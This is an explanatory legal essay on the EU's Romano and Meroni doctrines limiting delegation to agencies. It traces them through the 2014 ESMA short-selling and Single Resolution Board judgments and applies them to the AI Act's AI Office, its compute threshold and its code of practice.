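# The Romano doctrine and the limits on delegating EU rulemaking on AI

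## Romano and Meroni: what the Court decided

The Romano doctrine bars the EU legislature from empowering a body outside the Treaty institutions to adopt acts having the force of law. It comes from a 1981 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in a pension dispute. Lawyers usually read it together with the older Meroni doctrine, which allows an institution to delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can review, but not wide policy discretion. Scholars have argued for decades about how far the Romano doctrine reaches. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, gives them a new case to consider because it leaves much of its detail to later rules, guidance and technical standards.

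The European Commission, the Union's executive, usually proposes EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then adopt. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) provides two ways to fill in details that a law leaves open, both mainly through the Commission. The Commission can adopt delegated acts under Article 290 to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law, subject to control by Parliament and the Council. It can adopt implementing acts under Article 291 to set uniform conditions for applying a law, usually under the control of a committee of member states.

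Neither article mentions EU agencies. An EU agency, such as the European Medicines Agency, is a permanent body with its own legal personality, set up by EU legislation rather than the Treaties. The first two date from 1975, and by 2014 there were at least thirty-five, according to Scholten and van Rijsbergen in *The Limits of Agencification in the European Union*. No Treaty article expressly allows the legislature to create such bodies or give them powers, and Volpato, in *Towards a Legal Framework for the Delegation of Powers in the EU*, calls their constitutional position problematic for that reason. Much of the worry concerns institutional balance, the principle that each EU institution must act within the powers the Treaties give it and respect those of the others. When Parliament and Council give an agency a power that the Commission could have had, they change both who takes the decision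 and who answers to Parliament for it.

### Meroni: the scrap levy

The Meroni litigation began in the 1950s in the European Coal and Steel Community, one of the organisations that became the EU. Ferrous scrap, which steelmakers melt down, was scarce inside the Community, and imported scrap was more expensive. The High Authority, the forerunner of today's Commission, wanted to keep the price of Community scrap from rising to the import price. *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) describes the compulsory equalisation scheme used to do this, whose cost all steel companies had to share. Private agencies in Brussels ran the scheme and calculated each company's contribution rate.

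Two Italian companies challenged the High Authority's demands for payment. They complained that the demands lacked reasons, and they also challenged the scheme itself. The Treaty made the High Authority responsible for attaining the Community's objectives, so the companies argued that it could not delegate this task to two bodies governed by Belgian private law.

In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the European Court of Justice accepted that the High Authority could entrust tasks to outside bodies, but set conditions that its delegation of the scheme to the Brussels agencies failed to meet. One condition follows the Roman law maxim that nobody can transfer more than he has. If the High Authority had run the scheme itself, it would have had to state reasons for its decisions and publish an annual report. It did not impose those duties on the agencies. As Scholten and van Rijsbergen explain,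 the agencies therefore had more extensive powers than the High Authority did, which breached the Treaty.

Lawyers now use "the Meroni doctrine" mostly to mean a further condition, which limits the kind of power that can be delegated. The Court would allow delegation of "clearly defined executive powers" if a court could strictly review their use against objective criteria fixed by the delegating authority. It would not allow delegation of discretion so wide that using it amounts to making economic policy. The Treaty listed several objectives that could conflict, and someone had to balance them case by case. A narrow executive power produces much the same result whoever exercises it, but wide discretion replaces the delegator's choices with the delegate's and so transfers responsibility to the delegate.

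The Court tied all this to the balance of powers in the Treaty, which it described as a fundamental guarantee for the companies subject to the Treaty. Chamon, in *EU agencies*, thinks later writers have misread that remark as a principle that protects the institutions from one another. On Chamon's reading, the judges' real concern was that a firm had few remedies against a decision imposed on it. If that is right, a public agency whose decisions a company can challenge in court is much less objectionable than the scrap scheme was.

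Meroni drew little attention until the 1990s, when the creation of many new agencies led lawyers to look for a precedent. In 2005 the Court applied parts of it to a delegation inside the European Central Bank and to another from the legislature to the Commission, so the doctrine still applied after the steel treaty had expired. But nobody asked the Court to test an EU agency's powers against it until the short-selling case of 2014.

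### Romano: one man, two pensions

Romano arose in a different area of law, social security. Regulation 1408/71 coordinated the social security rights of people who moved between member states for work. To help apply it, the Council created the Administrative Commission on Social Security for Migrant Workers, which is separate from the European Commission. This body handled administrative questions and questions of interpretation arising from the regulation, and pensioners could gain or lose money as a result of its work. An amended version of Article 107 of a companion regulation, 574/72, reproduced in the database Lexploria, had the Administrative Commission fix the date for determining certain currency conversion rates.

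Giuseppe Romano was entitled to pensions in Belgium and Italy. The responsible Belgian institution, the Institut national d'assurance maladie-invalidité (INAMI), awarded him a reduced pension, relying in part on a calculation scheme that the Administrative Commission had issued. The Labour Tribunal in Brussels paused the case and made a reference to the Court of Justice under Article 177 of the European Economic Community Treaty, which allowed national courts to ask the Court to rule on points of Community law. The Court ultimately had to decide whether the Administrative Commission's decisions bound national institutions. If they did, INAMI had no choice of method; otherwise, it had to justify the reduction from the regulation itself.

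On 14 May 1981, a chamber of three judges of the European Court of Justice decided *Romano v INAMI*. In the widely cited paragraph 20, it held that the Council may not empower "a body such as the Administrative Commission" to adopt "acts having the force of law". National institutions could use the Administrative Commission's decision as guidance, but it could not oblige them to adopt a particular method of calculation. Scholten and van Rijsbergen describe this as a finding that the delegation was unlawful, though in practice the decision survived as advice.

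The Court gave two grounds, and it is worth keeping them apart because they have aged very differently.

The Court relied in part on Article 155 of the EEC Treaty, which provided that the Commission would exercise the powers the Council conferred on it for implementing the Council's rules. Chamon (2013), in *Relying on soft law to circumvent the constitutional objections to agencification*, takes the Court to have meant that the Council could empower another body to implement its rules, but that this body had to be the Commission. ("Agencification" means the growth in the number and powers of agencies.) That restriction has to be inferred, because the words of Article 155 on which the argument rests state what the Commission does with powers it receives, without saying that no other body may receive them.

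The remaining ground was the lack of judicial review. Article 173 of the EEC Treaty allowed actions against acts of the Council and the Commission, and Article 177 allowed national courts to refer questions to Luxembourg. The Court found that neither article opened the Administrative Commission's acts to review. If the Administrative Commission's scheme had bound INAMI, Mr Romano would have had no way of getting the Court of Justice to strike it down. This ground is easier to defend than the one based on Article 155, and Volpato treats control by the Court as an indispensable condition for the lawful exercise of any delegated power in the EU. The lack of review is also easier to cure, and the Lisbon Treaty later opened the acts of agencies and similar bodies to review. By contrast, according to Chamon, Treaty changes since 1981 have mostly strengthened the Commission's position as the body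 that implements EU law, so the Court's reference to Article 155 seems to carry more weight today than it did then.

### General rules, or every binding act?

"Acts having the force of law" could mean only rules that resemble legislation, or it could mean anything legally binding, even a letter refusing one applicant a licence. The broader reading would cover many more agencies, because many decide individual cases but few issue general rules in their own name.

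The other language versions favour the narrower meaning. In French the Court excluded *actes revêtant un caractère normatif*, and in German *Rechtsakte mit normativem Charakter*, both of which mean "acts of a normative character". A normative act in this sense is an act of general application, meaning that it applies to a class of persons or situations described in the abstract. If the judges meant this, they left open whether a body like the Administrative Commission could take a binding decision about a named person.

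The Court's grounds support the opposite reading, and Chamon finds them more persuasive than the wording. Neither ground depends on how many people an act affects. If implementing powers belong to the Commission, they include individual decisions as well as general rules. If the problem is that no court can review the act, a person subject to an individual decision is no better off than one subject to a general rule, and may well be worse off. Chamon therefore concludes that Romano would seem to prohibit such bodies from adopting any kind of binding measure, as Alexander Türk had suggested in 1996.

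The broad reading of the 1981 judgment is probably the better one. Courts give reasons so that others can work out how far a ruling goes, and the reasons given here fully support the broad reading. The legislature, however, did not follow it. In 1994 it created the Community Plant Variety Office and a trade mark office, the Office for Harmonisation in the Internal Market, and gave both the power to take binding decisions on individual applications. Academic defenders of such powers pointed to the agencies' limited mandates, or distinguished administrative from legislative discretion.

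The courts raised no objection either. In the 2008 *Schräder* case, which Chamon discusses, the Plant Variety Office had rejected a man's application for a plant variety right, and he asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the decision. The judges reviewed it and allowed the office wide discretion on complex assessments, citing case law about the Commission as though the difference between the two bodies did not matter. That is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Meroni or a broad reading of Romano. But it is only modest evidence against either reading, because no one had yet used the two doctrines to challenge an agency's powers in the EU courts.

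### Which judgment matters more for agencies

Lawyers cite Meroni far more often than Romano when they write about agencies. Chamon has argued that this priority is wrong, and the facts of the two cases give the argument a good deal of support. The Brussels agencies in Meroni were set up under Belgian private law and were wholly outside the Community's structure. The Administrative Commission in Romano was a public body that the Council had set up by regulation to help apply Community law, so it was much more like a modern EU agency.

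The two doctrines also prohibit different delegations. Choosing a date for currency conversion involves little economic policy, so a legislature that defined the task tightly could probably delegate it under Meroni. But a binding date applies to everyone whose benefits need converting, so the delegation fails Romano on either reading. Giving an agency broad latitude to grant or refuse individual licences may satisfy the narrow version of Romano and still violate Meroni. Meroni also leaves open the difficult question of when a power counts as discretionary, whereas Romano, at least in its broad version, only requires knowing whether the act is binding.

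Some scholars reject the premise that EU institutions delegate powers to agencies. To delegate is to hand over a power of one's own, and Yves Gautier, in a 1995 thesis that Chamon cites, argued that the legislature does not do this when it founds an agency. Parliament and Council do not register trade marks or certify aircraft, so they have no such power to transfer and instead create a new one. A related argument, which Chamon reports from other authors, concerns the source of the agencies' powers. Under the coal and steel treaty, the High Authority itself held detailed implementing powers. Under the EEC Treaty, implementation lay mainly with national administrations, so on this view an agency's powers come from the member states rather than from an EU institution.

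These objections seriously weaken Meroni but affect Romano much less. Meroni's rule that a delegate cannot receive more power than the delegator holds makes little sense if there is no delegator. Paragraph 20 of Romano concerns whom the Council may empower, and neither of its grounds depends on whether the empowerment is called a delegation. The Commission would still have its claim under Article 155, and Mr Romano would still have had no way to challenge the rule. This may be the best reason to think that Romano is the more serious obstacle.

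### Agencies draft, the Commission adopts

Applying both doctrines strictly would leave agencies unable to bind anyone or make discretionary choices. Chamon remarks that so weak a body would rarely be worth founding, because an agency has its own legal personality and budget. The Commission nonetheless considered that both judgments applied. It had an interest in doing so, because a strict reading limited the powers of potential rivals. In 2008, the Commission cited Meroni when it refused to take up Parliament's amendment to let the EU's energy agency impose fines.

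For general rules, legislators worked around these limits by having the agency do the technical work and produce an opinion or a draft, while the Commission adopted the binding act. This respected Romano in form, because the agency's text had no legal force of its own. It also addressed Meroni, because the Commission officially made the final choice, whatever weighing of interests had gone into the draft.

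The technical standards for financial markets show how far legislators could extend the arrangement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up three supervisory authorities, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. Their founding regulations, all from 2010, task them with drafting "regulatory technical standards", detailed rules that supplement EU financial legislation. An authority submits its draft to the Commission, and the draft binds banks and traders only once the Commission endorses it through a delegated act under Article 290 TFEU.

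The Commission formally has the final decision, but the preamble to the securities authority's regulation leaves it little discretion. The preamble states that the Commission should amend a draft only in "very restricted and extraordinary circumstances", such as when the draft is incompatible with EU law, breaches proportionality or runs counter to the basic principles of the internal market in financial services. The stated reason is that the authority is the body in close contact with the markets and knows best how they work from day to day. If the Commission wants changes, it must first send the draft back to the authority with its comments. It must also act within a time limit.

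Even without these restrictions, the Commission would find it hard to depart from a draft. The expertise sits in the agency, and a Commission official who disagreed would have to find other experts, probably outside the EU's own structures, which would undercut the case for having the agency. Chamon accuses the legislature of "kicking this constitutional can down the road". The Commission formally adopts the act, but the agency has made most of the choices, and Parliament cannot control an agency as it controls the Commission. The procedures are also slow, which matters when markets are falling. In 2012 the legislature dropped the arrangement for one emergency power and allowed the securities authority to prohibit short sales in its own name, which the United Kingdom challenged in court.

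## The short-selling case: how far the limits were relaxed

Short selling means selling shares or other securities that the seller does not own, in order to profit if their price falls. Heavy short selling in an unstable market can drive prices down further. After the financial crisis, the EU harmonised its rules on the practice in Regulation 236/2012. Article 28 gave emergency powers to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency founded in 2010. ESMA could require traders to disclose information, attach conditions to certain transactions, or prohibit them. Its measures prevailed over any earlier measure by a national supervisor.

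The United Kingdom opposed Article 28 during the negotiations, lost, and in May 2012 asked the Court of Justice to annul it. The European Law Blog's commentary *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* suggests that the British government probably cared more about its financial industry than about the constitutional balance of powers. The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's more important cases, dismissed the action on 22 January 2014 in Case C-270/12, *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*.

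### The conditions on ESMA's power

The judgment depends heavily on the limits written into Article 28. *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (2014), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out these limits. ESMA could act only against a threat to the financial markets or the stability of the financial system that had cross-border implications, and only if national supervisors had taken no measures or had taken measures that did not adequately address the threat.

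ESMA then had to consider how far its measure would address the threat or help national supervisors monitor it. The measure could not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, where traders move business to wherever the rules are loosest. It also could not damage market efficiency out of proportion to its benefits, for instance by making shares harder to trade. Before acting, ESMA had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, and notify the national supervisors. It had to review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could adopt delegated acts specifying the criteria for deciding when a threat existed.

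### Meroni: how much discretion is too much?

The UK argued that these conditions still left ESMA to make policy. According to Scholten and van Rijsbergen's summary, it said that deciding whether the conditions were met involved "a very large measure of discretion", and that the choice of measure had significant consequences for economic and financial policy. It also argued that some of the factors, such as the level of uncertainty among traders, were highly subjective.

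The Court rejected this in paragraphs 41 to 54. It noted that the EU legislature had created ESMA, whereas the scrap agencies in Meroni were private-law bodies. It also found that Article 28 gave ESMA no autonomous power beyond the framework of its founding regulation. It relied above all on the conditions, which in its view defined ESMA's powers precisely enough for a court to review their use against the legislature's objectives.

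The Court applied a softer test than the strict reading of Meroni, which left agencies with almost no real choices. It accepted that ESMA had some discretion and asked whether the regulation confined it. The regulation's conditions confine ESMA's decision to intervene better than its choice of what to do next. ESMA officials would still have to judge whether stopping a fall in bank shares was worth the loss of liquidity, and the judges in Meroni had objected to a delegate weighing conflicting objectives case by case.

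Niilo Jääskinen, the Advocate General in the case (an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges), gave the better defence of the result. He thought that the legislature had already made the essential value judgments. Parliament and Council had decided that financial stability could justify suspending an otherwise lawful trade, and had set the grounds and time limits for doing so. ESMA had to apply that decision to a particular market. Applying it still involves judgment, but much less than designing a policy on short selling would.

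### Romano: what review by the courts can prove

A ban on short selling a bank's shares applies to everyone who might want to short them. The UK therefore argued that Article 28 allowed ESMA to adopt general measures with the force of law, which Romano had forbidden. It stressed that such a ban was neither an individual decision nor a bundle of them, even if it covered very few stocks. This plea should have succeeded on either reading of the 1981 judgment, since even the narrow one rules out binding acts of general application.

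The Court answered in paragraphs 63 to 67 that the Treaty had changed. In its view, the Treaty framework, and in particular Articles 263 and 277 TFEU, "expressly permits" agencies and similar EU bodies to adopt acts of general application. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, Article 263 has allowed the EU courts to annul agencies' acts that are intended to have legal effects on others. Article 277 allows a party to other proceedings to argue that an agency's general act is unlawful and should not apply, even after the deadline for seeking annulment has passed. Article 267, which succeeded the provision the Brussels tribunal used to refer Mr Romano's case, also covers agencies' acts, so a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether one is valid.

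This resolves Romano's objection about judicial review. A trader who objected to an ESMA ban in 2014 could challenge it in court in several ways, though an individual seeking annulment still had to meet the Treaty's conditions for bringing an action.

"Expressly permits" goes too far, however. The two articles concern what a court can do with an agency's general act once it exists. They would make little sense if agencies could never adopt such acts, so it is reasonable to infer that some may. But they do not specify which agencies, or what the legislature may ask them to decide. Scholten and van Rijsbergen similarly object that the possibility of review does not settle how much discretion an agency may have.

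Romano's other ground was the Commission's claim to implementing powers under Article 155 of the EEC Treaty. The Court did not return to that argument when it dealt with Romano. It came closest when replying to the UK's plea about Articles 290 and 291.

### Are Articles 290 and 291 a closed system?

The UK argued that Articles 290 and 291 laid down who could adopt general rules below the level of legislation, and that Parliament and Council could not add agencies because those articles did not mention them. This is essentially the Article 155 argument from Romano, applied to the current Treaty articles.

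In paragraphs 77 to 86 the Court held that Articles 290 and 291 do not form a closed system. It acknowledged that no Treaty provision says the legislature may give powers to an agency, but found that several provisions presuppose it can, because they provide for review of what agencies do. The Court then found that ESMA's power fell outside the situations covered by Articles 290 and 291. Article 28 called for specific technical and professional expertise, and it was part of a wider set of rules equipping national supervisors and ESMA to deal with threats to financial stability. The Court concluded that Article 28, read together with those rules, did not undermine the Treaty's system of delegation.

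The argument from judicial review is sound, but it shows only that agencies may have some powers. The UK could have accepted that and still maintained that general rules belong to the Commission. The ruling therefore depends on the claim that ESMA's power was of a different kind, and the Court did little to explain the difference. Scholten and van Rijsbergen quote an example from Ellen Vos, a scholar of EU agencies. The EU's trade mark office decides whether to register a mark, and the Commission decides whether to approve a novel food. Both apply legislation to an application, so it is hard to see why only the Commission's decision should be an implementing act.

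If a power's classification depends on who holds it, the legislature can avoid Article 291 by giving the power to an agency. Expertise is not much of a limit either, because it is the usual reason for founding an agency. The Court rejected the idea that implementing powers must go to the Commission, at least for ESMA's emergency measures, but it did not make clear where the exception ends.

### The legal basis, and the Advocate General's advice

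Article 114 TFEU, the main legal basis of the AI Act, allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market. The UK also argued that this article could not support an agency's power to take binding decisions against individual firms. The Court disagreed, holding that in technically complex fields the legislature may choose how to harmonise laws, including through individual measures about particular products where general laws are not enough.

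The judges departed from their Advocate General on this point. Jääskinen objected that ESMA would be replacing the decision of a national supervisor that might well disagree with it, which he did not regard as harmonisation (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation should be annulled*, September 2013). He suggested Article 352 instead, which requires unanimity in the Council and obliges the Commission to draw national parliaments' attention to its proposal. Scholten and van Rijsbergen regret that the Court ignored this argument about democratic input. But Jääskinen would have rejected the UK's pleas on delegation, so his advice to annul Article 28 does not support a strict reading of Meroni or Romano.

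### What remains of Romano

Scholten and van Rijsbergen conclude that Romano's ban "no longer seems relevant", because the Lisbon Treaty supplied the judicial review that was missing in 1981. They see the 2014 judgment as a new delegation doctrine, under which the legislature may give an agency binding powers if it defines them precisely, attaches conditions that limit the agency's discretion, and leaves their use open to judicial review. Consultation duties and time limits can help to limit that discretion.

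The European Law Blog's account suggests a narrower reading. According to the blog, the Court found that ESMA's power was not quasi-legislative because the legislature had delegated only clearly defined executive powers. On this reading, the Court did not abandon Romano, and an agency still may not exercise quasi-legislative power.

It is unclear what such a ban would now cover. It cannot cover every act of general application, because the Court allowed ESMA to adopt those. It would most plausibly cover powers to supplement or amend legislation with lasting rules, which Article 290 assigns to the Commission. A short-selling ban by ESMA changes nothing in the regulation and lapses unless ESMA renews it. The detailed technical standards for financial markets, by contrast, remain in force until someone changes them, and the legislature has continued to leave their adoption to the Commission.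 This distinction is coherent, but the Court did not make it. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, calls this part of the judgment underdeveloped and finds that it had no clear legal consequences.

More broadly, Scholten and van Rijsbergen complain that the Court left the limits unclear. It borrowed the UK's phrase "very large measure of discretion" and denied that ESMA had one, which implies that a smaller measure is acceptable but does not indicate how much smaller. It used "delegation" when discussing Meroni and "conferral" when discussing ESMA, without explaining whether the difference mattered. It also did not say which institution should hold an agency politically accountable. They argue that the judgment was so lenient that it gave governments no reason to settle these questions by amending the Treaties.

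Some of this is a lot to expect from one judgment, since courts usually decide the case in front of them. But the conditions in Article 28 were unusually tight in combination, and the judgment did not make clear which of them a legislature could drop if it wanted to give an agency a permanent rulemaking power.

### Guidelines that bind nobody

The relaxed rule relies on courts being able to review agencies' actions, so it is weaker where review is difficult. Agencies exert much of their influence through soft law, such as guidelines, which is not binding but has practical or indirect legal effects. The founding regulations of the financial agencies require national supervisors and firms to make every effort to comply with guidelines. Simoncini describes how a duty to justify any deviation, and the public naming of those who do not comply, can make a formally optional text hard to ignore.

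*FBF v ACPR* (C-911/19, 2021), a dispute between the French banking federation and the French banking supervisor, concerned European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should govern and control their products. As Simoncini reports, the Court confirmed that only acts intended to produce binding legal effects can be challenged in an action for annulment under Article 263. It still agreed to review the guidelines' validity and interpretation under Article 267 because a national court had referred the question.

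This closes part of the gap that troubled the judges in Romano. A national court today could ask the Court of Justice whether guidance like the Administrative Commission's is valid. But a bank that objects to a guideline cannot challenge it directly in the EU courts. It needs a dispute in a national court to which the guideline is relevant, and a judge willing to refer the question. A firm that complies to avoid trouble with its supervisor may never have such a dispute.

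### When the Commission must endorse an agency's choice

The Court considered EU agencies' binding powers again in *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (C-551/22 P, 2024). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that handles the "resolution" of large failing banks, which means restructuring or selling them under special rules instead of ordinary insolvency. In June 2017 the European Central Bank found that Banco Popular, the sixth-largest Spanish banking group, was failing or likely to fail. The next day the SRB adopted a resolution scheme that transferred the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. According to Simoncini, the Commission approved the scheme less than an hour later.

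Investors asked the General Court to annul the SRB's scheme, and that court accepted that they could sue the agency. On appeal, the Grand Chamber ruled that they had to sue the Commission instead, because the scheme became binding only through the Commission's endorsement.

The reasoning, as the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised it in its case-law digest for June 2024, follows directly from Meroni. Resolving a bank means weighing financial stability, the integrity of the internal market, the budgets of member states and the interests of shareholders and creditors. Only EU institutions may establish policy on such matters. The legislation therefore gives the Commission 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary aspects. The Commission may also, within 12 hours, propose that the Council object on two of these aspects, the public interest and the amount taken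 from the EU's resolution fund. If either institution objects and requests changes, the SRB has eight hours to make them. The Court considered this enough to prevent a transfer of responsibility to the agency. In Meroni the High Authority had kept only the power to refuse approval, whereas here the Commission and the Council can substitute their own assessment for the SRB's.

That distinction is real, but we can learn little from it about how much the Commission actually decides. The General Court had allowed the Commission to give its reasons largely by referring to the SRB's. Simoncini reports Filipe Brito Bastos's objection that nobody can then tell whether the Commission used its own discretion or simply validated the agency's decision. The speed of the Banco Popular approval adds to the worry. The Commission had an observer at the SRB's meetings and so could follow the scheme as it took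 shape. But Simoncini also reports Chamon's argument that the High Authority had an observer with a veto in the scrap scheme, and the delegation was still found unlawful.

The Court also stated in this judgment that the principles on delegation to agencies depend solely on whether an agency has received a broad discretionary power or precisely defined executive powers, not on whether it adopts individual or general acts. Taken at face value, this means that Romano adds no separate limit, because a general rule faces the same test as a decision about one bank. The statement is good evidence that little remains of the 1981 doctrine, but it is not conclusive. The Court was describing the principles it drew from Meroni and the 2014 judgment, and it did not need to rule on general acts in a case about a single bank.

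Moving responsibility to the Commission can also affect who can challenge a decision in court, because a particular company may be unable to have an act reviewed even when the act is reviewable. On 15 May 2025 the Seventh Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an appeal by the Russian bank Sberbank in another resolution case. Sberbank could not challenge the SRB's scheme, which was only a preparatory act, or the Commission's endorsement, which was not of direct concern to the bank under Article 263.

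Simoncini finds two models of accountability in these cases. ESMA may act alone within conditions set by legislation, while the SRB must share its assessment with the Commission and answer to it. She suggests that the choice should depend on how much discretion is involved.

The Grand Chamber took much the same approach in *ABLV Bank v SRB* on 11 December 2025. In 2018 the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had decided that resolving ABLV, a failing Latvian bank, was not necessary in the public interest. The bank argued that the SRB had no power to take a formal decision against resolution. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), the judges held that it did, and that the 2024 ruling on endorsement concerned only decisions to adopt a resolution scheme. An agency that decides against resolution exercises less discretion, because it does not have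 to choose among resolution tools, impose concrete measures or commit money, and it acts within objective criteria set by the legislation. The SRB's chair, Dominique Laboureix, welcomed the confirmation that the agency could take such decisions without endorsement by other institutions.

The Council can overrule the SRB's finding that resolution is in the public interest, but a finding that it is not in the public interest is final unless a court annuls it. This is slightly odd, since the second judgment may be just as difficult.

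## The AI Office and the powers kept by the Commission

Romano does not directly apply to the AI Office, largely because the office is part of the European Commission. Romano limits the powers the legislature may give to bodies outside the Treaty institutions, and the Commission is a Treaty institution. Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, and provides that references to the AI Office mean the Commission. When AI Office staff prepare a fine or a binding order, the resulting act is the Commission's.

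Neither ground of the 1981 Romano judgment is a problem here, because the Commission holds the implementing powers and people can challenge its binding acts before the EU courts.

Parliament had instead proposed an AI Office that would, in effect, have been an EU agency. In June 2023 it adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the office as an independent EU body based in Brussels and accountable to Parliament and the Council. The office would have had legal personality, and member states would have controlled it through a management board, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The Commission would have had a place on the board, alongside the EU's data protection supervisor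 and its agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

The tasks in Parliament's summary were modest, however. The office would advise national and EU authorities, monitor whether they applied the law consistently, help coordinate national supervisors, mediate in serious disagreements between them and coordinate joint investigations. Although Parliament's version would have made the office more independent of the Commission, none of these tasks involved making binding rules, so even a strict reading of Romano would probably have allowed them.

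### Who does what under the AI Act

The legislature amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the following division of powers.

| Power | Who exercises it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts (Article 97) | The Commission, after consulting experts from each member state | Parliament or the Council can block an act or revoke the power |
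| Implementing acts (Article 98) | The Commission | A committee of member states |
| Guidelines (Article 96) | The Commission, with the AI Board involved | Nobody has a veto, but guidelines do not bind |
| Supervision of general-purpose AI models (Articles 88 to 94 and 101) | The Commission, through the AI Office | The EU courts, which can also change the amount of a fine |
| Supervision of certain AI systems (Articles 75 to 75d) | The Commission, through the AI Office | The EU courts, with a limited role for national judges in inspections |

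General-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have their own chapter in the Act, and only the Commission can enforce it. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a model and ask for access to its source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

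Two advisory bodies assist the Commission. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office runs its secretariat and attends its meetings but has no vote. The scientific panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which may lead the Commission to use its investigative powers. Neither the Board nor the panel can bind a company, so the Romano doctrine does not restrict them either.

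### The enforcement powers added in 2026

The new regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the AI Office's new powers began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). These powers concern AI systems (the products built on models), which national authorities mostly supervise.

Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, the largest online platforms and search engines. The first category has exceptions for several areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, police and border authorities, financial institutions and the courts.

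For these systems the office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority and some others. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to explain its system or keep data. If a company offers to change its conduct, the office can make the offer binding and close the case. Otherwise it can find an infringement, order the company to comply and fine it, but it must first send the company its preliminary findings. Fines for practices that the Act prohibits outright can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

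The regulation also divides judicial review between national courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union. Where national law requires a warrant for an inspection, a national judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the office's decision was lawful, and it may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

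Articles 75a to 75c repeatedly provide that "the AI Office" may adopt decisions, but these decisions still belong to the Commission because Parliament and the Council left Article 3(47) unchanged. Someone who read only Articles 75a to 75c could easily mistake the Office for an agency. The Commission's old objection to giving the EU's energy agency the power to fine is much weaker when the Commission imposes the fines itself.

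One of the new provisions involves delegation in the ordinary sense. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale, and for those under the AI Office's supervision, the Commission must entrust the assessment to "notified bodies", which test and certify products. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and it can withdraw the task immediately if they perform it badly. This delegation is probably compatible with Meroni, since the bodies check systems against existing requirements. It would be harder to defend if the requirements were so vague that the bodies had to decide what they meant.

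### The compute threshold

The clearest example of a rulemaking power in the AI Act concerns the computing threshold for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. A model legally poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII.

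To raise the threshold to 10^26, the Commission would adopt a delegated act under Article 51(3), which requires it to amend the figure when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. It would consult experts from every member state before adopting the act, then notify Parliament and the Council. Either could block the change by objecting within three months, and either could extend that period by another three. Either could also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this.

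A developer could challenge the new figure in the EU courts either directly or when contesting a later decision that relied on it, just as a trader could challenge a short-selling ban.

If Romano is applied strictly, the legislature could not have given this power to an independent agency. The threshold applies to every developer and has legal consequences for anyone above it, so changing it is an act of general application, which even the narrow reading of the 1981 judgment bars an agency from adopting. An agency could at most have drafted the change for the Commission to adopt.

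The answer is less obvious after the 2014 short-selling judgment, because general application no longer bars delegation in itself and setting the threshold takes technical expertise. A court could also check the figure against the definition of high-impact capabilities. If models trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations had fallen far behind the leading ones, the court could see that the figure was out of date.

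Even so, giving an agency the power in Article 51(3) would probably be unlawful. Unlike the securities authority's temporary bans, a new threshold would last until someone changed it. Article 51(3) also contains few of the detailed conditions that persuaded the Court in 2014. Choosing the threshold also involves policy, because a lower one puts more companies under costly duties in exchange for more oversight. The most serious problem is that changing the threshold means amending the AI Act. Article 290 TFEU provides for the Commission to make such amendments, and the Court approved the securities authority's power partly because it fell outside Article 290.

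An agency could more plausibly receive the power to designate individual models under the criteria in Annex XIII, provided the legislature made those criteria tight enough. That would give the agency considerable influence over who bears the extra duties without letting it change the law.

### The code of practice

The duties are broad, and a code of practice fills in much of the detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office invites developers and national authorities to help draw it up, with support from civil society, academics and other outside experts. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

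Following the code is voluntary, but like the financial agencies' guidelines, it can still influence companies a good deal. A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A developer that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

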